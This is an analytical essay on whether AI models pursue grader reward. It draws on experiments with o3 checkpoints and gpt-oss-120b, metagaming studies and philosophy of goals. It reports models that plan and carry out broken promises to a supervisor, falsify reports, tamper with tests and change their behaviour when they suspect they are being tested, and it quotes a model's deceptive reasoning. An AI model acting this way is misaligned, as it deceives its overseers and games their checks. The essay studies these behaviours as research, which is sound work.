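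Most of the claims concerned trivial choices in Python code: single or double quotation marks, a one-line list comprehension or an explicit loop, and two ways of handling errors. None of these choices is more correct than its alternative, so a model has little reason to change its habits except to please someone. The researchers set the grader against the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law. The law was a control, because they expected models to care about it least.

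### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions and starts to write more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too and be writing them for the users. The researchers call this inference *belief transfer*.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that belief transfer ruined the team's early experiments. The team trained a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an EU regulation that favours comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership cares about complying with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions to please them. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents named, so the shift did not show whom it was trying to please.

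The solution was to give the grader and a rival opposite preferences and train two copies of the model, with the preferences swapped for the second. Here f is a feature such as list comprehensions, G is the grader, D is the rival, and R is the share of answers that contain f.

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − R(G prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

The invented numbers below show what different models would do if the rival were the users.

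| What drives the model | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| The users' preference | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Having read a lot about comprehensions | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Both preferences equally | 50% | 50% | 0 |

When the documents describe users who dislike comprehensions, the model can no longer be writing comprehensions for the users' sake. The third row shows that the gap also cancels any general increase in comprehensions that the documents cause.

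A difference in percentage points can mislead near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move. The team therefore usually compares *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the rate. A rise from 50% to 54% is an increase of 0.16 in log-odds, while a rise from 1% to 5%, also 4 points, is an increase of 1.65.

The gap measures the grader's influence only relative to the rival's. Suppose the grader's preference moves the log-odds by g towards whatever the grader favours, and the rival's preference moves them by d towards whatever the rival favours. If b is the model's ordinary tendency, the log-odds of f are b + g − d in one copy and b − g + d in the other. The gap is therefore 2(g − d), which can grow because the grader's preference influences the model more or because the rival's influences it less.

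### The grader's influence during o3's training

The team applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. All four came from reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training, so the results don't describe the released model. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 versions, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then gave the versions 14 kinds of coding task.

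The grader's average lead over each of the three rivals grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, and the researchers put the probability of a real increase at practically 1 in each case. The gaps between pairs of rivals, such as users and the EU law, changed much less, which reduces the ambiguity between g and d. If only the users' influence had fallen, the gap between users and the leadership would have changed too. The influence of all three rivals could have fallen together, but a fictional EU law presumably had little influence to begin with.

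The increase was clear on short Python exercises, but results were mixed on longer programming tasks. In coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the grader's lead over users probably shrank. The researchers do not know why.

Another experiment tested a choice with moral weight. In a task called Broken Promises Coding, a model needs an editing tool to finish its work, but must first promise a supervisor never to use it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these two priorities.

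| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The swap multiplied the late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise by almost 70 (a log-odds gap of about 4.2) and the early checkpoint's by about 2 (a gap of about 0.75). The researchers found the same pattern in a second task, where a model can falsify a report to avoid a penalty.

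In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late checkpoint's reasoning restates the documents' claim that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considers whether an honest refusal would pass the grader and concludes that the tests would fail. It goes on to lay out a plan to make the promise and break it, with the note "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor."

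The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% does not show that the documents taught the model to lie. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but hardly changed when it learned that the leadership demanded honesty and the grader did not.

The early checkpoint is harder to interpret, because both sets of documents pushed its promise-breaking well below its starting rate. If the documents had changed only its beliefs about the grader, the ones describing a grader that favoured completion should not have made it more honest. The researchers suspect that so much text about promises made honesty more prominent in general. Or the early checkpoint may have given some weight to both authorities, one of which demanded honesty in each set. Under both explanations, the 16-point gap between the two sets is safer evidence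 about the grader's influence than either rate alone.

### Models with a known aim

The researchers checked their method on models whose aims they had chosen, because nobody independently knows what o3 aims at. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they collected cases where the model followed instructions to act for the chosen authority, rewrote its reasoning to present pleasing that authority as the model's own wish, and trained the model on the rewritten cases.

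On the short Python exercises, the method identified the right authority for all three models. The grader-pleasing model, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On the three other kinds of task, the method still worked for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring the grader.

The researchers attribute this result to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and when they asked each trained model whom it served, the user-pleasing one named its authority least often (82% of the time, against 99% and 94%). But in a separate test of behaviour it acted for its authority in 72% of cases, slightly more often than the other two did, so it was not obviously a poor example of a user-pleasing model. Better support for the method is that the training moved the gap towards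 users on all four kinds of task. The method seems better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing which authority the model favours most.

Højmark's team also tested two models that Redwood Research had independently trained on coding tasks, where they learned to tamper with the tests. For list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points, which is consistent with Redwood's earlier judgment that Kimi had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

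This result also bears on Turner's distinction between specification gaming and reward optimization. Learning only to edit test files would not explain why a model changes its quotation marks to suit a grader. The documents never mentioned test files, so the cheating seems to have come with a more general readiness to do what graders reward. This readiness is still different from wanting reward for its own sake or trying to control it.

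### Does the finetuning reveal a disposition or create one?

The best reason to think the method reveals something about the original models is that they all read equivalent documents, yet the late checkpoint reacted much more strongly than the early one. The documents alone can't explain that difference, so something in the checkpoints must already have been different.

That difference might lie in how the checkpoints absorb documents rather than in whom they aim to please. All four answered almost perfectly when the researchers asked directly what the grader preferred, but later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often while writing code. In the longest stretches of reasoning on ten of the tasks, the rate rose from about 1% to 11%.

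The researchers then looked only at answers where the model had recalled the preferences correctly, and the grader's lead still grew on average. This check provides limited evidence because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tasks. It may also select answers in which the model was going to obey the grader anyway, since a model that cares about graders is more likely to mention them. One could reply that thinking about the grader more often is part of being a reward-seeker. The team's definition supports this reply, since it requires a model to represent its grader.

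The experiments also show how hard it is to change a belief and nothing else. The leadership-pleasing model was trained on documents saying that EU law prefers comprehensions and others saying that the leadership prefers loops. It almost always gave the leadership's preference correctly, but it gave the EU's correctly only 27% of the time. A copy trained only on the EU documents answered correctly every time, so those documents were not the cause of the errors. When the model answered wrongly, it sometimes recalled both preferences and then gave the one that would please the leadership. Its aim was interfering with its report of what it believed, which complicates a method that infers aims by controlling beliefs.

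Finetuning on documents can also weaken the disposition it is meant to measure. Before this finetuning, the three specially trained models acted for their chosen authority in about 70% of cases. Afterwards they did so in 37% to 46% of cases, though still much more often than for the others. The researchers list such side effects among the method's limitations. They assume that the documents change only the intended beliefs, but did not compare the models before and after on a wide range of unrelated prompts.

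The researchers tested finetuned models whose weights differ from those of the frozen checkpoints, so the procedure resembles a fink, which changes an object at the moment of testing. It is a definite fact about o3's late checkpoint that finetuning on these documents would turn it into a model that breaks 87% of its promises. This is evidence about the checkpoint's own aim only if the finetuning left its way of choosing between authorities roughly unchanged. That assumption is more plausible for comparisons between checkpoints, where many of the finetuning's side effects should be similar, than for the size of any one gap.

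### When models recognise the test

The team also tried a much easier method, which was to state the conflict in the prompt. They told each model which coding style the grader rewarded and which one users or the leadership preferred, then swapped the two styles. Both o3 checkpoints tended to favour the style the grader rewarded. But this tendency did not grow consistently with training, and in some versions of the prompt it was stronger in the early checkpoint.

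The results of such a test can be fragile, as they were for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had been through safety training. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, the model favoured the grader over users by 40 points and over the leadership by 19. Adding a short line that tends to make models consider whether they are being tested changed these gaps to −5 and −9. In one transcript the model wrote, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?"

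Some models chose the users' style because they expected the real grader to reward loyalty to users. Such a model is pursuing the signal, but the test counts it as pursuing the outcome. To tell the difference, an observer has to know which grader the model has in mind.

The team concludes that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't rank models by it. Part of the argument is circular, because the team expected reward-seeking to increase with training, faults the prompts for not showing an increase, and trusts the finetuning partly because it showed one. The team also has independent evidence against the prompt results. The late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its response to any preference stated in a prompt, and it reasoned more often about being tested. Still, the claim that reward-seeking grew during o3's training depends on trusting the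 finetuning over the prompts, and on a single training run.

Finetuning avoids the problem only as long as models don't notice that someone has planted their beliefs. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs of suspicion and confirmed only one case, in which a model wondered whether the grader's preference was a "red herring". The search could find only doubts that the models wrote down, and the researchers are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models.

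### What models write about graders

A more direct approach is to read what models write as they reason. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study *metagaming*, which they define as reasoning about oversight or feedback that is not part of the task's own story. In one example, a model that has to fill in a survey for a safety board writes, "But we only care about grade for this conversation."

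This reasoning became more common over the same stretch of o3's training. In alignment tests, the share of answers where the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming also increased in a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise.

Later alignment training reduced metagaming only from 62.1% to 58.3% of answers in an impossible coding task. In a task where a model can falsify a log, it reduced metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether these larger drops mean that the model now behaves well for good reasons or that it has stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

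Even when a model's reasoning can be read, it often doesn't reveal why the model acted. Models switch between theories about who is watching and what the watcher wants, then do something that several of those theories would support. A participant in the online discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* adds that the model often persuades itself that a forbidden action is what the developers really wanted. Such a model isn't knowingly choosing the signal over the outcome, because it has concluded that the two agree.

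### The explanation from demand characteristics

In psychology, *demand characteristics* are cues that let people in an experiment guess its purpose and adjust their behavior to fit it. For example, a volunteer playing a prison guard who works out that the researchers expect cruelty may be cruel to please them.

Something similar could happen to language models, which have already been trained on text about reward and safety tests when reinforcement learning begins. If a model guesses what a task is testing and the guess improves its score, training makes such guessing more common. This process doesn't require the model to want reward or to have a hidden goal.

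This explanation fits the rise from 2% to 20.6% and could account for most of what Højmark's team found. It is consistent with their conclusion, because by their definition a model that works out what the grader wants and acts on it is a reward-seeker, whatever its motive. Their definition also covers a model that pleases graders only to avoid modification, like some of Mallen's fitness-seekers. The explanation is an alternative to the stronger claims that the model values reward or is scheming.

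If the behaviour comes from guessing the purpose of a test, it should fade when the cues are removed, either in ordinary work where nothing suggests a test or when the model has good reason to believe that nobody is grading it. Under the same conditions, a schemer might pursue a goal of its own. The experiments with planted beliefs can't separate these possibilities, because they used short exercises and staged dilemmas. The researchers chose ten of their tasks because they thought ambiguous situations would make models think more about grading.

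### Habits, degrees and the two readings

The 2026 essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A coding model may keep presenting unfinished work as a success even to a user who plainly dislikes it. A model that was trying to please its judge would stop, so this looks like a reflex. According to the essay, models also adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and how a model behaves depends on the context.

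The results from planted beliefs are evidence of flexible pursuit, at least in coding tasks. A fixed habit can't explain why the late checkpoint shifts towards single quotation marks after reading one set of documents and towards double ones after reading another. In this respect it differs from the CoinRun agent, which kept running right whatever happened to the coin.

Højmark's team treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree and relative to a range of tasks. A model might think about graders when it writes code and about the user's feelings when it chats. This suits a goal reductionist, for whom "reward-seeker" sums up behaviour over some set of situations. A reductionist can accept that the early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time under one belief and 24% under the other without having to say whether it was really a reward-seeker.

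A goal realist can accept the same figures. The model may have a state that tracks the grader's wishes and that coding tasks activate more often than conversations do. Or it may have several competing drives, with the drive to satisfy graders winning more often in the late checkpoint. There is some evidence of a common cause. In the models that the researchers had trained to please an authority, and in the gpt-oss-120b version that had learned to cheat, an authority with its largest lead over a particular rival in one coding feature tended to have its largest lead over the same rival in the others. But each comparison rests on only three pairs of authorities, and a reductionist would expect a general habit of pleasing graders to produce the same pattern.

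An average gap can't show which of these readings is right, because very different models can have the same average. Suppose one model follows the grader completely in three kinds of task out of ten and ignores it in the rest, while another partly follows it in all ten. Both might have an average gap of 30 points. The engineers could trust the first model's work in seven kinds of task and would know which three to watch, but they would have to allow for the grader's influence in all of the second model's work.

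## Goals that are settled only later

A frozen policy's response to every rug room is already fixed, even if the engineers have yet to discover it. A policy that is still learning may have its weights changed by being in the room. For such a robot, "nothing settles its aim until a new situation arises" may mean that the aim is not yet fixed, and not just that nobody has observed it. Further training, memory and reflection can all change a system in this way, and the effect of training is the easiest to calculate.

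### One step of learning

Suppose a robot that is still learning meets a rug for the first time. It has a 50% chance of hiding the dirt there, and otherwise it will use the bin. Let a single number x control the choice through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

P(hide) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

At the start, x is 0. The grader reports "clean" either way, so hiding the dirt and binning it both earn a reward of 1. The policy-gradient rule adds α · G · ∇ log π to x. Here the last factor is 1 − P(hide) if the robot hides the dirt, and −P(hide) if it uses the bin. With a step size α of 1, one visit to the room has these effects:

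| What the robot happens to do | Change in x | New chance of hiding dirt |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the dirt | +0.5 | 62% |
| Uses the bin | −0.5 | 38% |

Now suppose the engineers run two identical copies, and by chance the first hides the dirt and the second puts it in the bin. Both earn the same reward, but their weights differ afterwards because each update strengthened whatever that copy had done.

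The first copy's chance of hiding dirt rises to 71% if it hides dirt again and drops to 47% if it uses the bin. On average x doesn't move, because a 62% chance of going up by 0.38 balances a 38% chance of going down by 0.62. But a strong habit tends to last, because a robot that nearly always hides dirt rarely tries the bin, so the update rarely has a chance to strengthen that choice.

The result also depends on whether the algorithm subtracts an average reward from G, which engineers do mainly to make learning less noisy. If it does, and that average is 1, both copies stay at 50% and neither forms a habit. If the infallible inspector issued the reward, hiding would earn nothing, so without the subtraction every change in x would favour the bin.

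### What the robot aimed at before the rug

The rug room can't have brought out a hidden goal in each copy, because the copies were identical and their goals would have to be opposite. Only the random numbers that selected their actions differed. Anyone who knew those numbers in advance could have predicted the two habits, but they would have learned about a random number generator, not about what the robot wanted.

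The facts about the earlier robot may still have been complete. Its 50% chance of hiding dirt was as definite as any other probability. Perhaps it was like a diner who doesn't mind whether she has soup or salad. Her attitude is settled, so it would be a mistake to keep asking which one she really wants.

The engineers can check whether the robot is indifferent in this sense. An indifferent diner will take the salad if it comes with free bread. Similarly, if the robot normally saves effort and is indifferent between the two plans, moving the bin a little closer should make it use the bin nearly every time. If the chance stays at 50%, the robot has no developed response to rugs, rather than having compared the plans and found them equal. That fits the robot in the example better than indifference does, since x doesn't depend on distance. Calling that robot indifferent between clean floors and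 "clean" reports would wrongly imply that it compares them.

On either description, the engineers can know everything about how the robot responds to rugs now, but which habit it will have next month remains open.

### Reading the future back into the past

Some philosophers of language hold that later events can help determine what someone meant earlier. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, imagines Edwin, who lives on an island where birds are the only things that fly. He calls them "aves", and believes that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly. If Edwin first sees a plane in the air, he calls it an ave, and when it lands he decides that not all aves are alive. He thinks he meant "flying thing" all along. If he first sees a plane on the ground, he decides that it isn't an ave, and later thinks he always meant "bird".

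Jackman thinks Edwin is right in both cases. This view, *temporal externalism*, distinguishes a meaning that is *unsettled*, because it depends on which future comes about, from one that is *indeterminate*, because even the actual future leaves it open. The same distinction gives four possibilities for a robot's aim:

| | Settled | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| **Determinate** | A frozen robot uses the bin in every rug room | A learning robot later forms a firm habit |
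| **Indeterminate** | A frozen robot's choices fit several summaries equally well | The owners scrap a learning robot before it meets a rug |

Ordinary speech sometimes works as Jackman describes. De Florio and Frigerio (2023) borrow an example about Leo, who is driving round Dijon and can't decide between Besançon, Metz and Paris. At that moment it isn't true that he is going to Besançon. He then chooses Besançon and drives there. The next day, someone who sees a police photograph of him at Dijon can correctly say, "Leo was going to Besançon." Similarly, once the first copy hides dirt every time, the engineers might say that it "was aiming at the report" from the beginning.

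They would be wrong to say that the copy hid the dirt because it aimed at the report. A random number led it to hide the dirt, and it came to favour hiding because it had done so. Edwin's case is different, because he already believed that only aves could fly, and that belief led him to call the plane an ave.

Copying causes another problem, because what the robot aims at on Monday shouldn't depend on how many copies the engineers train on Tuesday. Jackman holds that if a community splits and the two halves give a word incompatible meanings, the word had no determinate meaning before the split. For the robot, this implies that it may have had a definite aim on Monday if the engineers train one copy on Tuesday, but had none if they train two copies whose habits diverge.

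Jackman can accept the result for language because speakers take part in a shared practice and expect others to refine it. *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) bases the view on "burden-shifting dispositions", roughly a speaker's present readiness to let something else determine what a word covers. The engineers have this readiness when they say "clean" without having thought about rugs. A robot could have it too, if it were built to pursue whatever its owner later decides counts as clean. The robot in the example lacks this readiness, so there is little reason to think its later habit determines what it aimed at earlier.

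### Buckner's forward-looking theory

Buckner also thinks content depends on future learning, but on what a system is *likely* to learn given how it learns now. This likelihood is a fact about the present system and its surroundings, even if the learning never takes place.

Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". Buckner says that she made a mistake about cats, because children who learn of this mistake reliably come to separate cats from tigers. She had never been able to tell the two apart, so one could instead say that her concept covered both and that she was correct. Buckner defines a state's content as the property in its environment that error correction makes the state systematically likely to track better, if the state changes at all. A frog that would go on snapping at pellets forever, whatever evidence of error it received, has no content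 of this kind.

In Buckner's theory, the system has to detect its errors itself. Someone who mistakes a decoy for a duck expects quacking, hears none, and revises their idea of what ducks look like, without being told that it wasn't a duck. Buckner excludes correction by a teacher who marks every answer right or wrong, because the teacher would already have to know what the state is about, and the theory is supposed to explain that.

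The theory can guide experiments. Ravens hide food more carefully when a rival is watching, but sceptics suggested that they respond only to the direction of the rival's gaze. Buckner and two colleagues trained ravens to steal food that they had seen through a peephole. Later, the ravens hid their own food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as if a rival were watching, though they had no gaze to follow. Buckner concludes that they had represented seeing all along. Some sceptics remain unconvinced, but the experiment shows that the ravens could use a new sign, the open peephole, to tell when to guard their food.

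A similar test could apply to a cleaning robot that can hear grit under its wheels. Suppose it pushes dirt under a rug, predicts a quiet floor, drives over the rug and hears a crunch. If such errors reliably lead it to stop treating hidden dirt as gone, then on Buckner's theory its state for "clean" was already about clean floors before it encountered a rug, and the new situation only revealed this.

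Sometimes no single revision is much more likely than the others. Buckner allows that a child's concept might not yet be settled between cat and tiger, and might split in two when she learns the difference. He also denies that a system can represent distinctions it could never learn to make. A robot that could never learn to detect dirt under a rug, however much evidence it received, could not have a state about floors with no hidden dirt.

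### When the only correction comes from the grader

Buckner's theory is about what a system represents, not what it wants. One could extend it to goals by saying that a robot aims at whatever it would pursue more reliably if its choices were corrected. But prediction errors correct a robot's expectations, not necessarily its choices, so a robot that aims only at the report can learn to predict every crunch and still keep hiding dirt.

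Suppose only the grader's reward corrects the robot's choices. Hiding dirt never counts as an error, because it earns 1. If the robot leaves the lens smudged over a spotless floor, it earns 0, which does count as an error, so training will gradually teach it to wipe the lens. On the extended theory, the robot therefore aims at the report.

This verdict is too hasty. The robot might still use the bin in every rug room, since the grader never penalises that either. Two robots with the same weights would also have different aims if one was going to learn from the camera and the other from the inspector. As with theories that tie content to history, the engineers would then learn something about the robot's teacher from its aim, but little about what the robot will do today.

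Treating the grader as one of the outside teachers Buckner excludes would fit his theory better. The robot would then have a goal in the extended sense only if it could find fault with its own choices. For example, it might lift the rug after the report reads "clean", see the dirt, and carry it to the bin. That would be good evidence that it aims at clean floors, but the behavior might not last, because further training will discourage the extra trip if the grader also rewards speed.

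### Agents that reason about their goals

A language-model agent can criticise its choices in words and store its conclusions in memory, so its aims may change without any update to its weights. Mallen conceded in 2026 that the behavioural selection model leaves out reflection and deliberation, and that these might be the main cause of AI motivations. Mallen also expects motives to change after deployment as systems gain better memory and communicate more. Culture likewise explains many human motives that natural selection does not.

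*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) describes how a well-behaved agent with no secret plan could settle on its goals only later, by reasoning about them. The agent finishes sorting some product reviews, asks itself why it was doing that, and answers that a user asked it to evaluate a product. Usually it will stop there and hand over the results. But its training has also taught it to clarify the purpose of each step, and there is no sharp line between asking about a step and asking about the user's request. If it asks why it follows requests at all, it may decide either that its goal is to help people as its developers intended, or that it merely acts on whatever text came earlier and can write such text itself.

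Training on long tasks discourages an agent from changing its goal halfway, because doing so makes it fail the task. This pressure fades once the agent stops changing goals in training, since there are no more failures to penalise. The restraint it has learned by then may be just strong enough for the training tasks but too weak for unfamiliar ones. An agent that realises its goals compete for its time also has a reason to rank them and protect that order, so an order it settled on in one afternoon could become permanent.

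This mechanism is plausible but has little evidence behind it. As of September 2025, the essay could cite no experiment that tested it directly, only some anecdotes and one long conversation in which Claude Opus 4.1 could produce many of the arguments but needed a lot of prodding.

The essay is also ambiguous about whether reflection finds an existing goal or creates a new one. Its title refers to discovery, but a footnote explains top-level goals mainly as "whatever the AGI decides to think of as its top-level goals". Developers could investigate this by asking many copies of one agent the same questions in different orders. If the conclusions vary with the order, reflection plays roughly the same role as the random number in the rug room. If nearly all the copies agree, the original agent at least had a firm disposition to reach that conclusion. A shared flaw in their reasoning might still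 have led them all to the same new goal, but developers could predict the result either way.

### Preferences that people construct

People's preferences can also depend on how someone asks about them. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, describes evidence that people often construct a preference when they have to state one, rather than report one they already had. In the best-known experiments, many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. Theories of rational choice assume *procedure invariance*, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *The Construction of Preference*, ask in what sense preferences exist if equivalent ways of asking produce different rankings. They list time pressure, the framing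 of the question and the difficulty of the task among the influences on people's choices.

The experiments on o3 had a version of this problem, because tests using conflicts stated in a prompt and tests using beliefs planted by finetuning gave different results about how o3's preference for the grader had changed.

But a preference that depends on how the question is asked may still be settled before anyone asks it. A robot with frozen weights might favour the bin when it compares two plans, and the rug when it scores each plan separately. Its weights would already determine what it chooses under each procedure, even though there would be no single answer to which it prefers.

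The rug example also requires that giving an answer changes the one who gives it. This can happen to people too. Someone who picks the safer bet may come to think of themselves as cautious and choose accordingly from then on. But Slovic claims only that people *often* construct preferences, and hardly anyone has to construct a preference about being burned.

### True on every continuation

Logicians have a precise way to describe statements whose truth depends on which future occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) represents time as a tree with one past and many possible futures, and calls each complete path through the tree a *history*. Under *supervaluation*, which Thomason applied to such trees in 1970, a statement is true now if it is true on every history through the present, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

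Suppose the engineers will freeze the robot after its first rug room. There are then two continuations to consider:

| Statement about the frozen robot | If it hides the dirt first | If it uses the bin first | Verdict beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will hide dirt more often than not | True | False | Neither |
| It will use the bin more often than not | False | True | Neither |
| It will favour one of the two | True | True | True |
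| It will always use the bin | False | False | False |

The third row shows what it means to say that a robot will have a preference although nothing yet settles which one. We can treat goals the same way and count "it aims at clean floors" as determinately true only if it is true on every admissible continuation. This works best for claims about a *lasting* aim. If a robot now uses the bin in every rug room, the chance that someone will retrain it next year is no reason to deny that it has that disposition today.

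Supervaluation has a drawback even for claims about the future, because it counts them as true only if what they predict is inevitable. If one continuation in a million leads to the rug, "this robot will use the bin" is not true, however reasonable it is to say so. The philosopher John MacFarlane softens this requirement by letting a statement's truth depend on when someone judges it. On Monday a prediction may be neither true nor false, yet on Wednesday people may correctly say that it was true on Monday. That fits what people say about Leo, but it doesn't help engineers who have to decide on Monday whether to sell the robot.

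### Who decides which continuations count

Under this definition, whether the robot has a lasting aim depends largely on which futures the engineers count as admissible. If they admit every physically possible future, hardly any claim about a lasting aim will be determinately true, since somebody could always retrain the robot to scatter dirt. If they admit only futures in which an inspector corrects every mistake, the robot will probably turn out to aim at clean floors, but only because they have assumed a good teacher.

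The same dispute exists in logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johan van Benthem sees no reason to consider every history when people reason about a particular situation for a particular purpose. Thomason and others reply that omitting some histories leads to contradictions in some scenarios where the future is open.

Jackman proposes a limit for language that does not depend on anyone's purpose. A later use of a word can reveal what people meant earlier only if it preserves enough of their established beliefs and habits, and no rival use preserves significantly more. English speakers once used "girl" for children of either sex, and the modern use doesn't show that they were mistaken. Under a similar rule, retraining the robot to scatter dirt would count as a change of aim. The rule would not settle the choice between the rug and the bin, because either habit preserves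 everything the robot did in training.

Admitting only the changes the agent would approve of is circular. An agent that reasons its way to caring about reports will probably approve of that reasoning afterwards, and so will one that reasons its way to caring about floors. Asking the agent beforehand avoids this problem, but it may have no settled view about which kinds of reasoning to trust, and its answer may depend on the wording of the question.

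So the engineers have to choose which possible futures to count, and they should state their choice. They might count six months of further training with the present camera, in the kinds of office where they plan to sell the robot, and exclude deliberate sabotage. The robot and its training program then determine what can happen in those futures, and the engineers can estimate this by running many copies. If 999 out of 1,000 copies end up using the bin, supervaluation yields only the verdict that the claim "it will come to use the bin" is not determinately true. The proportion would be more useful to a customer with ordinary dust, while a customer with toxic dirt would want to know what the remaining copy did.
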